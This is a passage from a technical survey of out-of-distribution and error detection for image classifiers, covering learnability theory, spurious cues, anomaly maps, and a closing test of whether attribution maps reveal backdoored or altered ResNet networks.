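| OOD, new class | Impossible | An apple labelled "frog" |
| OOD, covariate shift | A very bright picture of a cat labelled "cat" | A very bright picture of a ship labelled "plane" |

The frog, the cat and the ship come from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened CIFAR-10's test images in three steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At the first step the images look different, but the network still classifies about four in five correctly, so whether to call them OOD is a matter of choice. At the last step one dog is so washed out that Guérin and colleagues wonder whether "dog" is still the right label.

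*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives similar examples for a car that reads traffic signs and was developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but barely covered by the training images. The network can also fail to learn a sign that the images did cover, and a detector that perfectly recognised unfamiliar data would miss that error.

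### What the features can show

Li and colleagues argue that scores computed from a classifier measure only whether its features or outputs are unusual, and that no better formula can make them test whether an image came from the training distribution. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two. Those features need not distinguish either animal from an airplane, so an airplane can have the features of a typical cat.

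They produced such a case with a ResNet-18 trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network was 95% accurate. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Dogs are about the hardest new class for this classifier, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

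Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. They call it an oracle because a real detector never gets the OOD examples. They did this for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as OOD data. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate held-out images. They describe the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score as an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid.

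"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose one feature is near 0 for every ID image and near −3 or 3 for OOD images, half on each side. Any linear score on this feature ranks half the OOD images above the ID images and half below, for an AUROC of 50%, but the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The oracle is a reasonable estimate of how well the features can separate ID from OOD images, but a nonlinear boundary might separate them better.

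Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This improved the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Their features therefore did contain most of the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance obscured it by including directions that didn't help.

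An operator can't repeat this, because choosing the directions required the OOD images. The best directions also vary between OOD datasets. On the smaller transformer, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are both designed to solve this problem using only ID data. On the transformers, they detected ImageNet-OOD little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse.

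### Uncertainty about the label

Another problem with scores based on logits is that they measure the classifier's uncertainty among known classes, which can be high even for an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. A picture of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and the classifier has to divide its probability among them.

Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify the ImageNet images to which several labels apply. Uncertainty was much higher on these than on other ID images. Detectors distinguished the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, even though the multi-label images all came from the classifier's own dataset.

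The opposite error is high confidence on a new class. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. On ImageNet classifiers, the logit scores did no better than chance at detecting the "striped" class of Textures. Some of the confidence on those pictures was justified, though, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found zebras, an ImageNet class, among them.

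Li and colleagues combined the two sources of information by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. This helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network computes cat-like features for an image of a dog, its logits will also be cat-like, so adding the scores cannot separate the dog from real cats.

### The original case for the Mahalanobis distance

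The Mahalanobis score of 2018 is based on the idea that a good model of the training features can identify inputs that don't fit it. Li and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-50 is evidence against this, because detection of ImageNet-OOD improved as they moved the fitted covariance matrix toward the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the training features have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, so that deviations in the second direction count 100 times as much. Moving the covariance matrix halfway to the identity makes the variances 1 and 0.505, and deviations in the second direction then count about twice as much. At the identity, both directions count equally and the score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

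This helps if the signal lies in the high-variance directions and hurts if it lies in the low-variance ones, as it did for house numbers. The experiment covers only one network and one kind of OOD data, so it doesn't show that the Euclidean distance is better in general.

### What richer features change

A practical reply is that few people deploy a network trained only to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks. Networks with broader training have more varied features, and detection improves as features become more varied. The table shows FPR95 from Li and colleagues' own tests. DINOv2 is a large transformer trained on web images without labels.

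| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2, large | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Some combinations of network and detector do better. With the best of 21 detectors, the EVA02 network that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted only 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD images. Such a detector rejects most images from new classes, whatever its score measures in principle. The conceptual argument implies that detectors will sometimes fail, but not how often.

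Part of the argument still holds. Even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the gap shrank slowly as networks grew. The best available detector scored well below the oracle, largely because of unhelpful directions. The same EVA02 network also accepted 65% of the mislabelled objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the AUROC of MSP for 54 networks. Above an accuracy of about 75%, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied a good deal with the pretraining data. It jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, so those networks had learned about the "new" classes before the test. Broad pretraining works partly by supplying knowledge that the ID classes don't provide, which is close to what Li and colleagues claim is missing.

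They also point out that detecting covariate shift from a classifier's outputs conflicts with the aim of making the classifier robust to it. Designers want a classifier to give the same answer for a dog in fog as for a dog in sunshine, and the better they succeed, the harder it is to tell from the outputs that the weather has changed.

### When detection can be learned at all

Li and colleagues criticise particular kinds of score. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask more generally under what conditions an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone.

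In their set-up, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID inputs. It picks a classifier from a set $\mathcal{H}$, whose members can give any of the known labels or the label "OOD". The risk $R_D$ is the expected loss on a mixture $D$ of ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of mixtures if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

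for every mixture in the collection. With enough ID data, in other words, the algorithm has to come close to the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, whichever OOD data turn up later.

The algorithm also doesn't know $\alpha$, the share of inputs that will be OOD. If $\alpha$ can take any value, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible only if

$$\inf_{h} R_D^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R_D^{\text{out}}(h),$$

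where the terms on the right are the lowest risks on ID inputs alone and on OOD inputs alone.

Overlap between the two sources can break this condition. In an extreme case, there is one known class, ID and OOD inputs look exactly alike, and each mistake has a loss of 1. Accepting everything gives an ID risk of zero, and rejecting everything gives an OOD risk of zero, so the right side is zero. But the lowest achievable risk on the mixture is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, which is 0.5 when half the inputs are OOD. The best policy switches from accepting everything to rejecting everything as $\alpha$ rises past 0.5, but the algorithm isn't given $\alpha$, so it can't determine when to switch.

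These are the main results, with their assumptions.

| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Any ID and OOD sources are possible, and $\mathcal{H}$ offers at least two ways to divide inputs into ID and OOD | Not learnable |
| The sources never overlap, $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ rejects each input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept | Not learnable |
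| The sources never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and confusing two known classes costs no more than rejecting an ID input | Learnable with a large enough network |
| Only finitely many ID distributions are possible, and the inputs are bounded | Learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, one classifier is nearly optimal both on the ID data and on all the OOD data that might accompany it |

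The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can divide in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning, so the second row shows how much harder the task is without OOD examples.

Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition in the third row, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. But the guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited ID data, and no real training set comes near that limit for a space this large.

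Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs. The ranking that works best against one OOD source may not be best against another, and there is no way to tell from the ID data which source the detector will face.

Theoretical results are more favourable for far-OOD detection. Fang and colleagues state in their 2022 paper that a nearest-neighbour detector learns the task if every OOD input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every ID input, the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, and the known classes are themselves learnable. In near-OOD tasks, ID and OOD data may overlap, in which case the impossibility results can apply. The paper leaves open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

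Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even when $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible classifier and the algorithm can take as many ID samples as the particular distribution requires. They also found sufficient conditions. One is a fixed gap $\tau$, and another is that the sources don't overlap and one of them has a smoothly varying density. If the ID data also lie in a region of limited size, a single sample size is enough for all the distributions in the collection.

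Their algorithm for the fixed gap accepts an input only if no OOD source consistent with the training data could have produced it. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the gap is 1 and the training points are 0 and 0.8. The detector accepts everything from −1 to 1.8, since an OOD point can't lie within 1 of an ID point. It may wrongly reject an ID point at 3, but such false alarms become rarer as training points fill the ID region. The algorithm is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$.

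The theorem's guarantee holds only if the algorithm is given $\tau$ and a gap exists in the space it measures. In the features of the airplane, cat and truck classifier, dogs overlap with cats, so the guarantee doesn't cover a detector that uses those features, even if the original photographs are well separated.

### How many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch

Guérin and colleagues used the true ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch.

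The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets, for 27 pairings. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images. Each pairing was run with a DenseNet and a ResNet.

Even for new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. Every image it rejected was an error, but it missed the classifier's mistakes on in-distribution images. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

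The figure for new classes depends heavily on the mix of images. If a share $\pi$ of the images belong to new classes and the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the ID images, a perfect OOD detector catches

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

of all errors. With the ResNet-34's error rate of 6.3%, that is 94% when half the images are OOD, 64% when a tenth are, and 14% when one in a hundred is. In a stream of 10,000 images with 100 from new classes, the classifier would make about 624 mistakes on familiar images, and the perfect detector would pass all of them.

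Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on the 54 combinations of network and OOD set: MSP, the energy score, ReAct with each of these, the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside boxes drawn around the training features. The detectors ranked differently at catching errors than at catching OOD images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way on OOD images. A comparison on OOD data is therefore a poor guide for choosing a detector to catch errors.

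They suggest fitting a detector without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a few unusual images can make a box much larger. With the misclassified images left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision.

They conclude that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch. That is right if the detector is meant to stop errors, but there can be other reasons to check where an image came from. Hodge and colleagues note that the safety evidence for an autonomous system holds only under the conditions the system was designed for. Even if the European car happens to read one Chinese sign correctly, its developers have no evidence that it will read the next one correctly.

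### Comparing scores on every source of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) raised a similar objection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and backed it with a much wider comparison. They tested scores from several research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. For a classifier of apes and bears, for instance, an unfamiliar breed of ape is a new variety, a meerkat is a near-OOD class, and a house number is far-OOD.

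Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The detector accepts images in order of confidence, and AURC averages the error rate among the accepted images over all cut-offs. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If the wrong one ranks third, the error rates after one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If it ranks last, the average is 6.3%.

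A method can lower its AURC by preventing errors as well as by ranking them better, whereas AUROC measures only the ranking. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability the classifier gives the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it separated correct from incorrect predictions with a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and with MSP as the score, it had a lower AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets.

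The table gives AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. For the new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the ID images that the classifier got wrong, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
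| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis score is better than MSP on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat the simple softmax scores over a realistic range of failures. They say the advantage of OOD scores is mostly confined to far-OOD classes. Their table shows a slightly broader advantage, since the Mahalanobis score also beats MSP with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set.

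They also found that many published MSP results may be too low because of rounding. If one logit leads the others by 20, the top probability differs from 1 by about two billionths. A 32-bit number can't store a difference that small, so the computer records exactly 1. It also records 1 for a lead of 30, so images that the logits would rank get the same MSP score. On the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for finding errors was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. Any comparison that used 32-bit MSP on a very confident network may have made other methods look better relative to MSP than they are.

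### Error detection in 2026

MSP has remained hard to beat at finding ordinary errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a different signal, whether the predicted label stays the same after mild changes such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression. On clean images, this signal was worse than MSP on average in every family of networks, and the paper recommends using MSP or the gap between the top logits to find errors on such images.

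Feature distances tend to do worse than confidence at detecting misclassified images, partly because an ambiguous image can still have familiar features. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), the most common errors of a ten-class classifier were 67 dogs classified as cats and 66 cats classified as dogs. Feature distance gave some indication of which predictions were wrong, but it ranked errors less well than confidence did, and combining the two did worse than confidence alone. These results come from a single run on one classifier.

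*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) also finds that OOD scores based on features consistently predict errors less well than MSP, but that one kind of distance can still add information to MSP. This distance measures how typical an image's features are of the predicted class, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. It can expose some confident errors that no score based on logits can, because the final layer ignores some directions in the features. Measures of how well an image fits one class rather than another mostly repeat the information in MSP.

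If low confidence identifies ambiguous images and distance identifies unfamiliar ones, a system could use a separate threshold for each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluated classifiers this way. Suppose an ambiguous dog has a top probability of 55% and ordinary features, while an apple has a top probability of 95% and features far from the training data. A threshold on top probability alone would have to exceed 95% to reject the apple, so it would also reject every ordinary dog with a top probability of 90%. With two thresholds, the system can reject the ambiguous dog for its low confidence and the apple for its distance.

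They measured the result by precision, the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly labelled, and recall, the share of all ID images that the system accepts with the correct label. Their main metric is the highest value of

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

over all pairs of thresholds. On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding an OOD score to MSP helped considerably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones.

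Part of any gain from a second threshold is built into the metric. Two thresholds can never score lower than one, because the system can set the second so low that it rejects nothing. The search for the best pair also uses the labels of the test images, including the OOD images. The metric therefore gives the best result the two scores could achieve, and an operator who must fix both thresholds in advance should expect a lower score.

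## Why a score for the whole image may not show the cause of an error

A system with separate thresholds for confidence and distance can report which of the two an image failed, but not which object, background or other property made the image unusual, because each score is one number for the whole image. A classifier's label usually depends on only part of what its features record, so a very unusual property can leave the label unchanged while a slightly unusual one affects it.

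### One background coordinate and one object coordinate

Take a network with two features. One, $b$, describes the background and the other, $o$, describes the object. For ID images, the two are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The detector uses the squared distance from the mean,

$$D^2 = b^2 + o^2,$$

and raises an alarm above 5.99, a value that 5% of ID images exceed. The label becomes wrong when $o$ exceeds 1.5, whatever the background.

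| $b$ | $o$ | $D^2$ | Alarm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | Yes | Right |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | Yes | Wrong |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | No | Wrong |

A detector might give the same score to two images, one of an ordinary dog in a strange place and one of a dog that looks like a cat. The classifier mislabels only the second. It also mislabels a third image, which the detector fails to flag.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold just below 4 would catch the third image, but it would also flag about 13.5% of ID images and still miss an error at $(0, 1.6)$. The classifier mislabels 6.7% of ID images, and the detector flags 5% at the original threshold. Only 1.6% are both mislabelled and flagged, so the detector catches about a quarter of the errors, and about a third of the images it flags are mislabelled.

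An alarm on $o$ alone would catch every error without a false alarm, but building it requires knowing which coordinate affects the label. The Mahalanobis score is also a sum over directions, so a detector could report 9 + 0 for the first image and 0 + 9 for the second. But a real network's directions aren't labelled "background" and "object", and many respond to both.

### One deviation among 1,024 directions

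With more directions, normal variation in the total can hide a large deviation in one of them. For 1,024 independent Gaussian directions with variance 1, the sum of squares has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 1024}$, or about 45.

Suppose an image deviates by five standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in all the others. Fewer than one ID image in a million lies that far out in a given direction. That direction contributes 25 to the sum instead of the average 1, which raises the total by about 24, or roughly half of the total's standard deviation. At the usual 95% threshold, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 13%. The same kind of noise from other directions weakened the Mahalanobis score on Ren and colleagues' artificial data.

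A detector could use the largest single deviation instead. With a limit of about 4.1 standard deviations, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, it would flag this image. But it would do worse than the sum of squares on a change spread thinly over many directions. A shift of half a standard deviation in every direction adds 256 to the sum of squares, which almost always triggers an alarm, but the largest deviation would exceed its limit only about 18% of the time.

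### Averaging over the image

The network discards some information before the detector computes any distance. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid of values for each feature, and the network averages the 49 values. A value of 49 in one position and 0 elsewhere gives the same average as a value of 1 everywhere. The average therefore doesn't show whether the response was strong in one spot or weak across the whole image, or where it occurred.

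Averaging also shrinks local deviations. If the 49 positions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/7. A shift of five standard deviations at one position moves the average by 5/49, or about 0.7 of the average's standard deviation. This adds about 0.5 to the sum of squares, compared with 24 in the previous example. Neighbouring positions in real images are usually correlated, so the average varies more and a local deviation stands out even less.

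### When the background helps decide the label

In the two-coordinate example, the background has no effect on the label, but real classifiers often use the background to predict the label. A spurious cue is a property, such as water behind a duck, that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of training birds shown on the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. At 50%, the background does not help predict the label. Only one OOD set, landscapes with land or water but no birds, shared the background cue. The table gives FPR95 for the energy score.

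| Birds on the matching background | Land and water scenes | iSUN scenes | LSUN scenes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

The network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", so the background alone was often enough to determine the label.

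The comparison down each column is the best evidence that a learned cue harms detection, because the OOD images stay the same while the training data change. But for the land and water scenes, the increase stops at 70%, and the results varied by 12 to 13 percentage points between training runs. The detector also accepted 60% of these scenes when the background carried no information about the label. These scenes are difficult partly because land and water appear in the training images, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

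In a second experiment, a classifier distinguished grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. About 83% of the grey-haired people in its training data were men. Ming and colleagues tested it on bald men, who share the cue of being male but have no hair to classify, and it labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired. The next table gives the FPR95 of five scores when 70% of the training birds were on the matching background. "Other OOD" is the average over the two scene collections and the house numbers.

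| Score | Birds: land and water scenes | Birds: other OOD | Hair: bald men | Hair: other OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| GRAM | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

On the bird classifier, the Mahalanobis score looks almost perfect when the test contains only house numbers and unrelated scenes, but it misclassifies more than two thirds of the empty landscapes as in-distribution.

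Ming and colleagues also proved that an OOD input can reach any level of confidence through a cue alone. Their model has two equally common classes, with Gaussian object features and Gaussian background features. If there are few enough training environments, some combination $s$ of the background features predicts the class equally well in all of them. An input whose object features favour neither class then gets the probability

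$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta s}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the cue predicts the class. With $\beta = 1$, a value of $s = 2.3$ gives 99% confidence, with no contribution from the object. Training a classifier to use the same rule in every environment doesn't necessarily remove the cue, because the cue works in every environment the classifier has seen.

### The colour of a pen mark

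The object a classifier is trained to recognise can also affect which anomalies a detector finds. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs without pen marks or colour charts to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs with these marks or charts, as well as on X-rays and pictures of industrial parts. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

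Most detectors were worse at finding marks whose colour differed from the lesion's. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like a lesion. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts and repeated the test to rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause.

One proposed explanation is that colour differences lie mostly along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives such directions little weight. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the effect for several detectors. The score therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as on how strange it looks to a person.

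Some methods search for spurious cues directly. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained network's activations into concepts and computes how each concept would change if a small training step corrected an error. Spurious concepts tend to become stronger when the step corrects a missed example of a class and weaker when it corrects a false positive. For concepts that are genuine evidence of the class, the change differs much less between the two kinds of error. The method needs no labels for the cues. However, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that a rarely used pattern can be clinically valid, so an expert often has to inspect an unusual pattern to decide whether it is wrong.

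### Anomaly maps

A map that gives every pixel its own anomaly score seems an obvious remedy, especially in factory inspection.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined a simple detector that measures the squared distance from an image to the nearest defect-free training images. The distance to a training image $u$ is a sum over pixels,

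$$\lVert x - u \rVert^2 = \sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2,$$

so each pixel's contribution is easy to separate. On five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, the detector had an $F_1$ score above 0.9. Its maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from fine detail in the background.

When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smooths out fine detail, the share of defects their detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The defects were still there, but the images' scores had fallen because the background contributed less. PatchCore, a much stronger detector that compares small patches of an image, also did worse after the change.

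The distance formula affects how much the background contributes to the score. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 10, while harmless background noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.2 each. If the formula sums absolute differences, the defect contributes 10 and the noise 200. If it sums squared differences, the defect contributes 100 and the noise 40.

| Distance | Contribution of the defect | Contribution of the noise |
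|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 10 | 200 |
| Sum of squares | 100 | 40 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 10,000 | 1.6 |

The experiments followed this order, with the detector least robust to the new resizing method when it used absolute differences and most robust when it used fourth powers. A high power helps detect concentrated defects, but it would be a poor choice for a faint stain across the whole product.

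*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the maps of several detectors with annotations of the actual defects. Every detector sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The wrong reasons differed between detectors, and combining the detectors reduced the problem. Good accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to the defects themselves. A map can reveal the problem if someone checks it against the image.

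Road scenes are a harder case. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, so MSP or the maximum logit can be computed at each pixel. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues applied the maximum logit to street scenes in this way in 2019. Per-pixel scores have an advantage over a whole-image score when the object is small. A box that covers 40 by 40 pixels fills less than 0.1% of a 2,048 by 1,024 street photograph, so it would hardly change an average over the image.

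Even a map that locates an unusual region may not show what caused an error. A network's confidence can be low along the border between two ordinary objects, which produces false alarms there, and it can label the box as road with high confidence, which produces no alarm. A map might also correctly mark an odd billboard while the network mislabels an ordinary pedestrian nearby. In image classification, an unusual region in the background may be harmless, as in the two-coordinate example, or it may be the reason for the label, as with the empty lakes that the bird classifier labeled as waterbirds.

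### Explanations by feature

Another option is to explain the score in terms of features instead of pixels. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) designed explanations for an analyst who reviews alarms. The analyst sees one feature at a time, starting with the most suspicious, and stops once the evidence is clear enough. The fewer features the analyst needs to see, the better the explanation.

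Their best method first picks the feature whose value has the lowest density on its own. It then keeps adding whichever feature makes the joint density of the chosen features lowest. It would show the background first for the image at $(3, 0)$ and the object first for the image at $(0, 3)$. Looking at features together can matter because values that are ordinary on their own can be very strange in combination, such as an age of 4 and a height of 1.8 metres.

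Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on more than 10,000 small anomaly-detection tasks, using trained models in place of human analysts. The method did far better than showing the features in random order. On a network-intrusion dataset with 41 features, the simulated analyst needed only about one on average.

An analyst could understand what these features meant. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 unnamed features, and an operator would learn very little from "feature 1,307 is too high." Siddiqui and colleagues also note that a detector can flag a real anomaly for an irrelevant reason. An analyst who follows an accurate explanation then looks at the irrelevant reason first.

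### Explanations by concept

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, tried to give the directions in feature space meanings that people could recognise. Their classifier distinguished 50 kinds of animal with 92.1% accuracy. The method learns a set of directions, called concepts, and measures how strongly each patch of an image matches each one. People can then name a concept, such as "furry dog skin", by looking at the patches that match it best.

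To check whether the concepts are sufficient, the method rebuilds the network's internal values from the concept scores alone and runs the detector on the rebuilt values. Detection completeness compares the two AUROCs after subtracting chance:

$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

If the original detector has an AUROC of 90% and the rebuilt one has 80%, the completeness is 0.75. The table compares concepts learned to explain only the classifier with concepts learned to explain both the classifier and the detector. The OOD images are scenes from Places.

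| Detector | Classifier's concepts | Concepts learned for both |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The classifier's concepts preserved at least 97.7% of its accuracy above chance in each case, but much less of the detectors' performance. An explanation of why a network chose a label may therefore leave out much of what determines the image's OOD score. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that feature directions with little effect on the label can carry much of the OOD signal.

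For images labelled "dolphin", the two most important concepts for the energy score looked like dolphin skin and a wavy sea. Choi and colleagues regard both as sensible, but the sea is background, so an empty sea could match that concept well and a dolphin in an indoor pool could match it badly. In another case, the detector accepted an OOD image labelled "collie" because the image contained something with furry dog skin. An operator can see from this that the mistake was understandable.

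The method has to learn its concepts from out-of-distribution images as well as in-distribution ones, so the concepts may not cover an unfamiliar kind of anomaly. High completeness shows only that the concepts are enough to reproduce the detector's performance. A different set might reproduce it equally well, and neither set would show what caused a wrong label.

### A test of attribution maps

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether the resulting maps reveal unusual behaviour deliberately added to a network. They compared altered ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random starting point.

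For each image, they measured how far the altered network's map $z$ was from the normal networks' maps $z_1, \dots, z_n$, relative to the distances among the normal maps:

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

$A$ is 2 if the altered network's map is twice as far from the normal maps as the normal maps are from one another. A useful method should give higher values of $A$ on the images that trigger the unusual behaviour. Denain and Steinhardt call this "localization", but they mean identifying these images, not the region within an image that causes the behaviour.

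Six networks had a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give a wrong label. Three were trained without a particular class. Four were trained on images that sometimes had the number of the correct class printed in a corner, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows the range of AUROCs for each kind of network, based on 40 normal and 40 abnormal images per network.

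| Attribution method | Backdoor | Missing class | Printed number | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 100% | 43–69% | 69–80% | 87% |
| Integrated Gradients | 94–99% | 46–61% | 42–85% | 85% |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99% | 58–81% | 53–55% | 76% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100% | 40–74% | 51–70% | 79% |

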